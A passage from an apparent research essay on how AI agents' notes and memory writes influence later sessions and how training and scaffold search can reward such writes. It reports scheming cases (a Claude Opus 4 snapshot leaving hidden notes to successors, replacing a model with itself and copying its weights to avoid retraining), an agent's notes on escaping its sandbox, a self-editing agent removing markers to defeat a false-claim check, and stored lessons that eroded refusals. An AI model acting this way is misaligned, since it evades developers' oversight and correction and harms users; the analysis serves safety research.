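In the repair example, a session earns 1 if it names the fault in words its reader understands, but it can earn nothing if it misjudges the reader. The reader's policy, π2, was given in the calculations, but a real agent that wants to shape its later contexts has to predict how a later session will respond.

To preserve a goal deliberately, an agent needs to foresee that the later session will start without what the agent now knows, and to predict what that session will do with a particular piece of text. An agent that can do neither may still change later sessions' behaviour by accident, for instance by recording too general a rule. Realistic valuation, which scores an edit by the behaviour that will follow it, depends on both predictions, while ignorant valuation requires neither.

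Neither prediction necessarily requires self-knowledge. A homeowner who leaves instructions for a house-sitter needs to know what house-sitters tend to get wrong, which has little to do with understanding the homeowner's own mind. An agent could likewise write for its successor as it would for any competent colleague. This works only if the successor responds to text roughly as such a colleague would.

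### An agent that denied its context had been summarised

Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, describes a program that monitors how full an agent's context is. When the context passes a set threshold, the program pauses the agent, has another model summarise the text, replaces the text with the summary and resumes the agent. Developers call this compaction. For a first test, Waites set the threshold to zero, so a single message triggered compaction.

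Waites then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent correctly explained what compaction is but said it had not happened yet. It agreed that its context contained a summary and described the contents accurately. When Waites asked how the summary got there, the agent said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. After Waites added one line to the context giving the number of compactions so far, the same model, given the same prompts, answered that there had been one.

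According to Waites, the agent could have recognised the change only by remembering a context without a summary and then one with a summary, and compaction erases the first context. In a causal influence diagram, the counter is an extra information link. Without it, nothing in the agent's context clearly shows that the context resulted from a compaction.

This is a single demonstration, not a controlled study. The zero threshold may also have made the mistake more likely, because an agent that knows compaction normally happens in long conversations has some reason to doubt it happened in a short one. The question was also about the past, and an agent could fail to recognise an earlier summary but still expect the next one.

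The mistake could still affect what an agent writes. Waites's system lets an agent pin a document so that it survives compaction word for word, but an agent that does not expect compaction has little reason to pin anything.

An agent's expectation that later sessions will rely on its notes can come from its scaffold. For example, Anthropic's memory tool comes with a warning to Claude that its context may be reset at any moment. A progress note written after that warning is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked out for itself what a later session would lack.

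### How models respond to inherited directives

An agent can more easily know that its successor will lack context than how the successor will react to a note. Nakayashiki (2026) measured such reactions in *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory*. The first version, from September 2026, covered twelve registered studies with 14,760 attempts, and a revision extended this to sixteen studies with 179,352 attempts.

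In the basic set-up, a model inherits six one-line memories, each linked to the archived record it came from, and may open one record before acting. One memory describes a targeted discount favourably, but according to its archived record, the discount hurt customer retention and must not be used again. The store can also contain a directive about what to check first, which points to the discount record either by the bare identifier "memory_73" or by a description of the same length, "a record that could invalidate a direction you are not currently planning to take".

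The paper tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, running each model 40 times per version. The models chose that record first in 1.7% of runs with no directive, 56.2% with the identifier and 91.2% with the description. The paper's headline effect is the 35-point difference between the last two figures (95% interval 31.2 to 38.8). It measures which record a model asks to open, not whether the model then made a better decision. The three GPT-5.6 models followed both versions every time, so the whole difference comes from the three Claude models.

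The effect did not clearly replicate in a second group of nine models, most of them open-weight. These models chose the record in 76.1% of runs with the identifier and 83.3% with the description. The difference was 7.2 percentage points, with an interval from 0.0 to 14.4, which narrowly missed Nakayashiki's preset requirement that the whole interval lie above zero. Fourteen runs had failed for technical reasons, and one way of filling in their results would have met the requirement. But the direction of the effect also varied between models. Nakayashiki concludes that the advantage is specific to the models tested, rather than a general effect of descriptions.

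A cautious writer might avoid choosing between the description and the identifier by giving both. The table shows how often six models chose the target record under each version. Some rows combine figures from different studies in the series.

| Model | No directive | Identifier | Description | Description plus identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1/40 | 0/40 | 40/40 | 0/40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2/40 | 6/40 | 40/40 | 1/40 |
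| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13/40 | 13/40 | 17/40 | 0/40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0/40 | 15/40 | 40/40 | 20/20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0/40 | 0/40 | 19/40 | 20/20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 |

Adding the identifier helps with Haiku 4.5 but stops the directive from working with Opus 5. With Fable 5.1, the combined version does worse than no directive. Knowing which company made the reader model would not be enough to predict these differences, since Anthropic made all five Claude models.

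Small changes in wording also affected the models' choices. When Nakayashiki added "(as stated)" to the description instead of the identifier, Opus 5 still chose the target in all 40 runs, but Fable 5 did so in only 3. Opus 5 followed the combined directive in 13 of 40 runs when it was labeled "set today", and in none when it was labeled "inherited". All three models that had rejected the combined version chose the target again when a line ratifying the directive was added. Allowing two checks instead of one had the same effect, if either check counts.

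The pattern extends beyond the discount scenario. On 72 generated scenarios, adding the identifier lowered the rate by 41.3 points for Opus 5 and 82.3 points for Fable 5.1, while the rates for Sonnet 5, the GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6 Astra changed by less than 9 points in either direction.

Nakayashiki makes no claim about why the models respond as they do, and the models' own explanations are little help. Opus 5's written reasons contained phrases about overriding an inherited priority in 38 of 40 runs with the combined directive, but they contained similar phrases in 37 of 40 runs where there was no directive to override.

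A writer that predicted the check correctly might still mispredict the decision that followed. In one study, models chose an action after seeing the record. In a scenario where the old record had been superseded, the description moved Opus 5's choice towards the current record by 100 points, but moved Fable 5.1's choice away from it.

These results show that the prediction can be difficult, but they don't show that models are bad at it, because Nakayashiki wrote the directives and no model had to choose between them.

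The difficulty also depends on the writer's goal. Getting a reader to believe a plain statement may be easier than influencing which memories it checks. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a companion study, gave models a memory stating a constraint that a newer record had withdrawn. Nakayashiki reports that when the models did not check that memory, their decisions followed the outdated constraint in roughly three out of four episodes. Earlier work with the same set-up had found that models mostly check memories that support their existing plan. A writer who knew only that successors tend to believe what they inherit could therefore influence them heavily, at least where checks are scarce.

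### Notes to successors in safety tests

Some agents have addressed notes to later instances of themselves. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes findings from Apollo Research's tests of an early snapshot. Apollo found the snapshot "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" to try to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo did not report how often this happened, and thought the attempts would probably not have worked.

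Most of the tests used a prompt telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic attributes the findings largely, but not entirely, to the snapshot's severe tendency to obey harmful system prompts, which the company had not yet corrected.

Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) adds that both the snapshot and the released model "very regularly" left notes so that a successor would have the context to keep following their goal, but again gives no figure. In one published transcript, Opus 4 is pursuing user safety on a social network whose owners plan to deploy a different model designed for engagement. Opus 4 replaces that model with what it takes to be a copy of itself, and compares file sizes to confirm the replacement worked. It then writes a content policy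 for the "new" model, "which is actually still me", and copies the policy to the new server.

This is better evidence of anticipation than most notes provide. The agent seems to have expected that an identical model with a fresh context might act differently, since it would not have needed a note if it had thought that copying its weights was enough to preserve the goal. Apollo Research likewise takes the case as one piece of evidence that models increasingly understand that they lack lasting memory but can leave notes. The transcript does not show whether the agent understood what would persuade its successor. The policy has headings, reasons and a recommendation, much as it might if it were written for a manager.

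In another transcript, the snapshot evidently intended a lasting effect that didn't depend on a reader, but it got the mechanism wrong. It wrote scripts to run at regular intervals and restore its preferred settings and files if someone removed them. It misconfigured the scheduled job, so the plan would probably have failed even in the simplified test environment. The script as published also misspells the name of one of the files it was supposed to protect.

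To measure the prompt's effect, Apollo Research compared prompts that only stated a goal with prompts that also said nothing else mattered. In one task, it also tried giving no goal. Without the added statement, the released model schemed, meaning that it covertly pursued a goal against its developers' wishes, about half as often as the snapshot. With it, the two models' rates did not differ significantly. These rates combine seven tasks and do not separate out notes to successors. Weaker forms of the script-writing behaviour occurred in a few runs without the statement, so it cannot account for all of that behaviour.

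The Anthropic system card also describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 read such notes. The system prompt told the model that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's control and that a file documented its previous efforts. The model read the file and followed its instructions without questioning them. Anthropic describes this as excessive deference to a user, here a past instance of the model. But the system prompt also told the model to continue, so the influence of the notes cannot be separated from that of the prompt.

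In a third scenario, the model found evidence that its creators would retrain it for military work. It copied its weights to an outside server and wrote a log that it described as documentation "for future instances". The log explained the decision but gave no instructions. It would have informed a successor, but it reads more like a record for anyone who might ask what had happened.

Published evidence on more recent models is thinner. Apollo Research declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Scheming research*, its list of assessments. AI Safety Turkey's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview discusses a study in which a model used external memory to evade oversight and an alignment audit failed to detect this. The researchers had made that model misaligned on purpose,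 so the study is evidence about whether such a strategy could escape notice, not about how often models adopt it unprompted.

### Notes from an agent in a sandbox

In 2026, OpenAI tested the cybersecurity abilities of an agent powered by GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the agent had left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to NDTV.

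*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a forum post, points out that "future versions of itself" could mean the same agent continuing its task, in which case leaving notes would be normal even though their content was not. The phrase could also mean agents working on unrelated tasks and graded separately. The post considers it more likely that the agent had no deliberate plan to help those other agents, because agents commonly leave notes as they work.

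OpenAI now encourages agents to keep notes. It says GPT-6 Astra can do so across context windows in Codex, its coding product, so that details survive without repeated summarising. An agent that had found a way around a restriction might record it for the same reason it would record a working build command. The note would be dangerous whatever the agent intended, since a later agent could follow it. Sify, citing WIRED and discussion of an OpenAI presentation, reports that in a separate case OpenAI agents passed discoveries to one another for nearly two months.

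### Strategy, role-play or habit

Notes like these have at least three possible explanations. The agent may have learned to write them strategically, expecting a later session to act on them in a way that serves its goal. It may be playing a role, because a test about an AI facing replacement resembles many stories in which the AI plots to survive. Or it may simply document its work out of habit.

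Role-play and obedience to the prompt are well supported as explanations of the Apollo cases, where the prompts supplied both the goal and the conflict. Habit alone explains those cases less well, because Opus 4 wrote its policy recommendation after checking that the replacement had succeeded, then copied the recommendation to where its successor would run. In the sandbox case, habit is the simplest explanation. The published descriptions do not establish that the agent chose its words to influence anyone.

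An experiment could separate the explanations by changing how the reader responds. It could use Nakayashiki's set-up but have a first session write the directive. The first session would have a goal it could achieve only if the second session opened a particular record. Before writing, it would see examples of how earlier readers had responded. In one condition, those readers would have followed identifiers and ignored descriptions, and in the other they would have done the reverse. The experimenter would also vary whether the goal arises in a dramatic conflict over replacement or in ordinary office work.

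| Explanation | If readers respond to different wording | If the dramatic conflict disappears but the goal remains | If the goal no longer depends on the second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Changes its wording to match | Still tries to steer the reader | Stops trying to steer the reader |
| Role-play | Keeps roughly the same wording | Mostly stops | Continues while the story lasts |
| Habit | Keeps roughly the same wording | Continues taking ordinary notes | Continues taking ordinary notes |

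Telling the agent to expect a different reader in each condition would reveal more than telling it that nobody will read the notes, because an agent is unlikely to suit its wording to the reader in both conditions by chance.

A second version would test self-knowledge. The experimenter would leave out the examples and tell the writer only that the reader is a copy of itself. If Opus 5 can predict its own responses, it should give the description and leave out the identifier. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol should also write for Opus 5. If Sol does equally well, Opus 5's success would not be evidence of special insight into itself, because it may reflect a general understanding of how models read.

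A model playing a scheming AI might adapt its wording to the reader as part of the role, so a change in wording would not by itself rule out role-play. The experimenter would also need to find the same adaptation in the office version, where nothing in the story suggests a scheming AI.

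## Whether training and search reward writes for their later effects

An agent's notes can come to suit the later sessions that read them, even if the agent cannot predict how those sessions will respond. This happens gradually if training makes the agent repeat the kinds of note that preceded good results. A search over scaffolds can have the same effect by building on the versions that score well. In both cases, the process has to credit a write for results that arrive after the session in which it was made.

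### When a costly note pays

Suppose that writing a note costs an agent 0.1 in session 1, because it takes time, and adds 0.5 to the reward in session 2. If training adjusts session 1's behaviour by session 1's reward alone, writing is worth −0.1 and the agent learns to stop. If training uses the sum of both rewards, with session 2 weighted by a discount factor γ, an agent that writes with probability p gains on average

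J(p) = p × (−0.1 + 0.5γ).

Training that increases J raises p if γ is above 0.2 and lowers it if γ is below 0.2. The calculation needs only a record of whether the agent wrote the note and what rewards followed. If the note becomes useful k sessions later, its benefit is weighted by γ^k. Training then raises p if the note helps within 15 sessions when γ = 0.9, or within 160 sessions when γ = 0.99.

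*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) states more generally that a write with a slight short-term disadvantage may still be preferable if it substantially improves later reasoning or retrieval. But the formula counts the note's 0.5 the same way whether the note records a useful fact or gets the next session to steer a user towards easier requests.

Under either kind of training, the causal diagram contains the path D1 → M → D2 → U2, which ends at session 2's reward. When training uses only session 1's reward, this path ends at a utility that the process does not maximise.

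*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) connects this kind of diagram to the learning process behind it. Its first example is a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown rewards. One graph shows the learning step by step, with arrows from each policy, action and reward to the next policy. Another shows the system after learning has settled, with a single arrow from the rule that sets rewards to the policy. Nothing in the first graph represents a goal, but under certain conditions the second can model goal-directed behaviour. Likewise, an incentive in the note example can describe the behaviour that training settles on, whether or not the model ever reasons about session 2.

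### Training a model to manage its memory

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a move from memory systems built on hand-written rules and prompts towards systems that learn what to store by reinforcement learning. In an early example, *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model called the memory manager adds, updates or deletes an entry, or does nothing, when a conversation contains something new. A second model then answers a question using the resulting memory. The manager's reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

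In their example, a user adopts a dog called Buddy and later another called Scout. An untrained manager treats this as a contradiction and replaces the first entry, while the trained one updates it to record both dogs. The write affects the reward only through a later answer, and the reward never specifies the right operation.

That reward follows a single operation. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, extended the credit over as many as 32 sessions. Their training works as follows:

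1. The program splits each session of a long conversation into chunks. One model, prompted for two different roles, extracts facts from each chunk and then inserts, updates or deletes memory entries.
2. The program runs the whole conversation several times, producing several different final memories.
3. Another model, which stays fixed, answers questions from each final memory. Each question belongs to the session that contains its evidence, so writes in session 3 get credit for questions about session 3. A memory that exceeds its length budget incurs a penalty.
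4. For each session, training compares the runs. A run with score r gets an advantage of (r − mean) / (standard deviation), and a positive advantage makes its writes in that session more likely.
5. For a random selection of sessions, the program restores the memory one run had just before that session, repeats only that session several times, and scores the memory straight afterwards. Training then compares these repeats with each other.

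Session 20 is repeated from one saved memory so that every repeat starts with the same contents. Separate runs would reach the session with different memories, and one might do well on its questions because of what it inherited. A useless write in session 20 would then get some of the credit.

The two kinds of score also create different incentives, by the path rule. Scoring the final memory gives a write in session 3 the path

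D_3 → M_3 → D_20 → M_32 → R_3,

where D_20 is a later decision about what to keep and R_3 is session 3's score. An entry worded so that the model hesitates to delete it would earn credit for surviving. The repeats end before any later session can act, so they contain no such path. Conversely, if session 20 deletes a fact from session 3, the loss lowers session 3's score and not session 20's, unless a question belongs to both. Yan and colleagues do not report entries that protect themselves in this way. These are consequences of their published formulas, not observed behaviour.

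The test used LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The baselines include plain retrieval; Mem0, in which an untrained model chooses the memory operations; and MemAgent, another trained system. All the systems in the table use the same 7-billion-parameter model. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer, and the judge's score comes from another language model.

| System | F1 | Judge's score |
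|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 9.0 | 12.2 |
| Mem0 | 30.6 | 53.3 |
| MemAgent | 40.7 | 71.5 |
| Memory-R1 | 43.1 | 61.5 |
| Memory-R2 | 50.6 | 81.0 |

The comparison with Memory-R1 is inexact because its figures come from the earlier paper, which split the conversations between training and testing differently. Removing the repeats from Memory-R2 itself gives a cleaner comparison. When a larger model answers the questions, F1 falls from 49.7 to 46.6 without the repeats, and the share of required evidence missing from memory rises from 6.7% to 10.2%.

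Credit assignment over many sessions also fails easily. Yan and colleagues trained first on 8 sessions, then 16, then 32. Without this gradual increase, F1 was 24.1 and 46.5% of the evidence was missing. They attribute this to early mistakes carrying over into later sessions.

Good memory management does not by itself show that training rewarded writes for their later effects. In the Memory-R1 experiments, a version trained only to imitate examples generated by GPT-5 reached an F1 of 39.5 on the same 7-billion-parameter model, about 70% of the way from Mem0's score to Memory-R1's.

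### Search over scaffolds

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that an edit was useful before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their search starts from one coding agent, built on a frozen model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The search picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scorers and agents with few working children, but every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
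2. The parent analyses its own benchmark logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The resulting child attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well enough.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks taken from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Versions of the search without the archive, or with the original agent making all the edits, did worse. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had not used. With that model, the original scaffold solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the discovered one solved 59.5%.

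The archive lets the search keep an edit whose benefit comes later. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, two edits produced agents that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded those edits, just as training on one session's reward discourages a note that lowers that reward but helps in later sessions.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine does not count descendants' results when it scores a parent. Suppose one edit raises an agent's score from 20 to 25 and the edited agent's descendants average 26, while another edit lowers the score to 18 but leads to descendants that average 40 (invented figures). Scoring the agents themselves favours the first edit, while scoring their descendants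 favours the second. An edit that keeps better records of failed attempts could likewise lower an agent's own score but improve its descendants' scores.

The delay between a write and its effect can also be much shorter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while running, so an edit can help with the current task.

### Making the editor editable

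In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next edit, and the agent could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. Its agent is a single program in which one part does tasks and another edits the whole program, including itself. The editing part receives the code, earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the program produces a changed copy, the copy is tested, and the result goes into an archive. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents from the archive, and the agent could not change them.

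Over 100 rounds, the median score on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper rose from 0 to 0.710 (95% interval 0.590 to 0.750). The starting agent scored 0 because it gave answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. With the editing part frozen, the median stayed at 0. A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the task reached 0.590, which was not significantly lower than 0.710.

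A transfer experiment gives better evidence that search can select edits for what they make possible later. From each earlier run, Zhang and colleagues picked the agent whose descendants had improved most, giving less weight to improvements that took more generations. This discount plays the same role as γ. They then froze the part of each agent that makes edits and gave it 50 rounds to produce a grader for mathematical proofs, a task the earlier runs had not included. The table shows the median gain.

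| What they transferred | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| The task-solving part | 0.100 |
| The editing part | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the part that made later edits. During the earlier runs, agents had also acquired a persistent memory that the starting program lacked. According to one entry, version 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, version 64 was better balanced, and a later version should combine the two. Agents in later rounds consulted these entries.

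Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the transfer to this memory and a tool for tracking performance, but they infer this from reading the code rather than from removing the memory and measuring the loss. The case also doesn't separate selection from foresight, because the editing model had information that more rounds would follow and may well have deliberately written the entries for them.

### An edit that defeated its own test

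The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports a search that rewarded the wrong edit. The underlying model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it had not, and produced fake passing test results. Zhang and colleagues set up a separate search to reduce these false claims. The agent's code put markers in its log whenever it used a tool. A checking program counted a false claim whenever those markers appeared in text the model wrote.

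One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits in its line of descent, but it still made false claims. Contrary to the instructions, an edit had removed the markers that the check used to detect them. Another agent scored 1.67 without defeating the check, after edits that partly fixed the problem, such as removing invented tool use from the output. A search that goes by score alone will select the agent that disabled the check.

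The model that made the edit may have been trying to evade the check, or it may have been tidying up, since a comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format. Selection works the same way in either case, because the score does not depend on the reason for an edit. In a diagram, the path runs from the edit through the logging code and the check's result to the choice of the next parent. The logging code corresponds to the observation function in the reward-tampering paper.

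Some evidence suggests that the model's own calls contributed. Zhang and colleagues found that edits of this kind were more common when they let the agent see the checking program than when they hid it. Selection by score would work equally well with a hidden check, so the difference suggests that the model made some use of the program when it could read it.

### Learners that change their own future inputs

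Researchers studied the same problem in much smaller learners before agents commonly kept notes. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners trained only for immediate reward would still act to change their later inputs. In one test, cooperating lowers a learner's immediate reward but improves its next situation, as writing the note does. Learners with a single level of training almost never cooperated, which counted as passing the test.

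Many learners failed when a second, outer level of training was added. One such method, population-based training, runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. Failures were common in large populations. A different outer learning method could also produce them, so the paper attributes them to sufficiently powerful outer learning in general.

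The note example shows why. Over k sessions, a learner that always writes pays the cost k times and gets the benefit k − 1 times, for a total of

0.5(k − 1) − 0.1k = 0.4k − 0.5.

A learner that never writes gets 0. The writer has −0.1 after one session, 0.3 after two and 3.5 after ten. If the outer process compares learners every ten sessions, it will copy the writer, even though writing lowers the reward of the session in which it happens.

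The paper's remedy, context swapping, moves learners between environments so that each one inherits the effects of another's actions. If a writer and a non-writer swap places after every session, the writer earns −0.1k and the non-writer 0.5(k − 1), and selection now favours not writing. Swapping greatly reduced cooperation in the experiments but did not always eliminate it. In a population of ten with very frequent replacement, learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

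The paper also includes a learner with no outer level, Q-learning with γ set to 0, that exploits a correlation. A similar mistake can occur with notes. Suppose an agent writes in nearly every session for a month and in almost none the next month. Sessions with writing usually inherit a note and earn 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while sessions without writing usually inherit nothing and earn 0. A learner that compares these averages without accounting for the inherited notes will treat writing as if it increased immediate reward. Starting repeated runs from the same saved memory, as Memory-R2 does, would avoid this mistake.

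These experiments used toy problems, so the rates they measured are weak evidence about language models. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents inherit code from their parents, now improve mainly by selecting among many candidates. These systems build in the outer level that the 2020 paper added as a test condition.

### Whether a learner takes changes to its later actions into account

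A write can also override what a later session would have chosen, as a hook does. Everitt and colleagues suggested in the reward-tampering paper that learning methods differ in how they treat later changes to an agent. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved results of this kind for changes to actions. In their model, the policy π proposes an action in state s, but the action that occurs follows another distribution, P_A(a | π, s). The difference might come from a supervisor's override, a safety constraint or damage the agent has done to itself.

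Q-learning values an action by

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. The formula assumes that the agent will carry out the best next action, so P_A does not appear in it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the resulting policy is optimal for a world *without* the modification, even though training took place in a world with it.

For example, suppose an agent can take a shortcut in session 1 that earns 1 but installs a faulty hook. Because of the hook, the agent carries out an action worth 0 in session 2 instead of one worth 5. Ignoring discounting, the methods value the choice as follows.

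| Method | With the shortcut | Without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct maximisation of total reward, as in evolution strategies | 1 | 5 | Avoids it |
| Q-learning | 6 | 5 | Takes it |
| SARSA, using the next action the policy proposes | 6 | 5 | Takes it |
| SARSA, using the next action that occurs | 1 | 5 | Avoids it |

Like TI-ignoring planning, the methods that ignore the hook don't protect the agent from damage, but they give it no incentive to evade a supervisor who overrides its actions. Methods that account for modifications can create that incentive. Langlois and Everitt cite earlier work in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions. They also show that the second version of SARSA may have no stable solution.

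The result that Q-learning ignores overrides covers only writes that replace the later choice. If session 2 reads a note and then chooses freely, the note is part of the next state s′, and Q-learning will credit session 1 for writing it.

The 2021 paper's experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the distinction helps classify newer systems. Scaffold search is close to direct maximisation because it tests each edited agent as a whole, including any faulty hooks. Memory-R2's method scores what later sessions actually did to the memory, not the best they could have done. One would therefore expect both to respond to writes that change later behaviour. This expectation extends the theorems beyond the simple, fully observed problems that Langlois and Everitt analysed.

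### Training on one session at a time

In the original example, a developer can remove the incentive by training on one session at a time, because writing the note lowers reward by 0.1 and earns nothing within its session. However, other factors besides per-session reward also affect which agent the developer ends up with, and a write can be credited for reward in later sessions in several ways.

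The first is the choice between trained versions. Developers commonly save copies of a model during training and keep the best, as Yan and colleagues do after each stage of Memory-R2. If the developer trains on single sessions but picks the copy that does best on a ten-session project, a copy that always writes notes beats one that never does by 3.5. Choosing once among a few copies is weak selection, but it becomes stronger if the developer repeats it and starts each round of training from the chosen copy.

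Credit for later effects can also reach session 1 through the grader. A grader that sees only session 1 might give a bonus for notes that look useful, and any bonus above 0.1 makes writing worthwhile. If the developer tuned the grader on the results of past projects, the bonus carries information about later sessions into session 1's reward. Adding an estimate of future reward at the end of the session would do the same. In both cases the agent learns to write notes that raise the bonus or the estimate, and these may differ from the notes the next session can use.

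The choice of training data is a third way that a note's later effects can influence training. A developer might fine-tune a model on one session at a time but take those sessions only from projects that eventually succeeded. The early notes would then be in the data partly because of what happened after them.

Finally, memory may persist from one training session to the next. A learner can then make the same mistake as the one that compared a month of notes with a month without, even if no reward passes between sessions. Resetting the memory between sessions prevents this mistake, but it doesn't stop the leaks through selection, grading or data.

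A developer could measure the strength of a leak with a version of the 2020 test. During training, the agent would sometimes be able to take an action that slightly lowers its reward in the current session and can help only the next one. Training on single sessions should make this choice rarer. If it becomes more common, the developer could restart from the same model and switch off the suspected routes for the leak one at a time, for instance by choosing between copies at random.

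## Harmful change that no incentive explains

Even if a developer prevented training from rewarding an agent for the later results of what it writes, the agent's notes might still make it behave worse in later sessions. Incentive analysis would miss this, because a note written for one purpose can also change behaviour that the agent has no reason to influence.

### Influence without an incentive

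Suppose a coding agent writes a note on how it finished a task. The note helps session 2 finish similar tasks, but it also makes session 2 more willing to carry out harmful requests. If U counts finished harmless tasks and H is harm, the diagram contains

D1 → M → D2 → U and D2 → H,

with no arrow leaving H. The path rule therefore excludes an incentive to influence H, which changes only as a side effect, like the timestamp in the repair example.

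Penalising the harm creates an incentive to avoid it, but the incentive may be too weak to change what the agent does. In an invented example, the note raises success on harmless tasks from 60% to 80% and compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 25%. Each success earns a reward of 1, and each act of compliance incurs a penalty of λ. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the note gains an average of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 per request and loses 0.01 × 0.15 × λ = 0.0015λ. The agent still writes the note unless λ exceeds 132 or it finds a wording that helps without the harm.

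Measuring how far a write moves behaviour, and in which direction, requires an experiment. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark for this purpose, defines the change as the difference between an agent before it updates itself and the same agent after K updates. It covers cases without an attacker, where the agent optimises for the current task or adapts too broadly to a user's feedback.

### Lessons from harmless tasks

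*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence of a side effect. The agents, whose model weights stayed fixed throughout, carried out ordinary web and household tasks and stored short lessons from them. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and added the three most relevant lessons to the context at each step.

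With a fixed store of lessons, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the agent carried out) rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Some rises were small. Qwen3-8B's rate went from 56.6% to 58.4% on one benchmark, but from 65% to 77% on another.

A longer context alone can degrade a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the lessons with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows attack success on harmful browser tasks for agents that kept adding lessons as they worked.

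| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore accounts for most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that most of the lessons described how to get things done. Some gave general procedures, while others gave steps, such as lighting a flame, that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

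In a third group of cases, the lesson mainly fixed the format of the agent's output, so that the agent could complete a task it had failed before. This group made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases on the browser tasks but 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the household tasks. These agents had become more competent but not necessarily more willing to do harm.

Attack success rose early, and no model returned to its starting level. When agents also stored memories of refusing harmful requests, they did less harm but refused more harmless requests. This suggests that the lessons shift agents' general readiness to act, on harmless and harmful tasks alike. An agent or a training process may then have an incentive to increase that readiness so that more harmless tasks get done, with the extra harm as a by-product.

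### Changes to memory, tools and workflow

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. The paper studsies agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the arrangement of model calls that produces an answer).

Three of the tests used requests for malicious code. After a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on tasks it had set itself, its refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software issues for three rounds and distilled strategies from them. With those strategies in its context, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

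The third test searched over workflows for solving ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and picked one. Given a malicious request, the selection step tended to choose a more detailed attempt, such as one with working attack code instead of a harmless simulation. The search had scored workflows on the programming problems, so nothing had rewarded this tendency for its effect on malicious requests.

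Shao and colleagues also compared changes to memory and workflow on a single model, Qwen2.5-72B.

| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 46.3% | 11.9% | 53.1% | 75.0% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

They conclude that the model was more susceptible to the workflow change. But the two rows have different baselines, probably because the two set-ups prompt the model differently. Refusals fell by 34.4 percentage points after the memory change and 30.7 after the workflow change, so the memory change did more damage by that measure. As a share of the starting rate, however, refusals fell by 74% after the memory change and 85% after the workflow change. Attack success also rose more after the workflow change. With one model and one method of each kind, the comparison can't show that workflow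 changes are generally more dangerous than memory changes.

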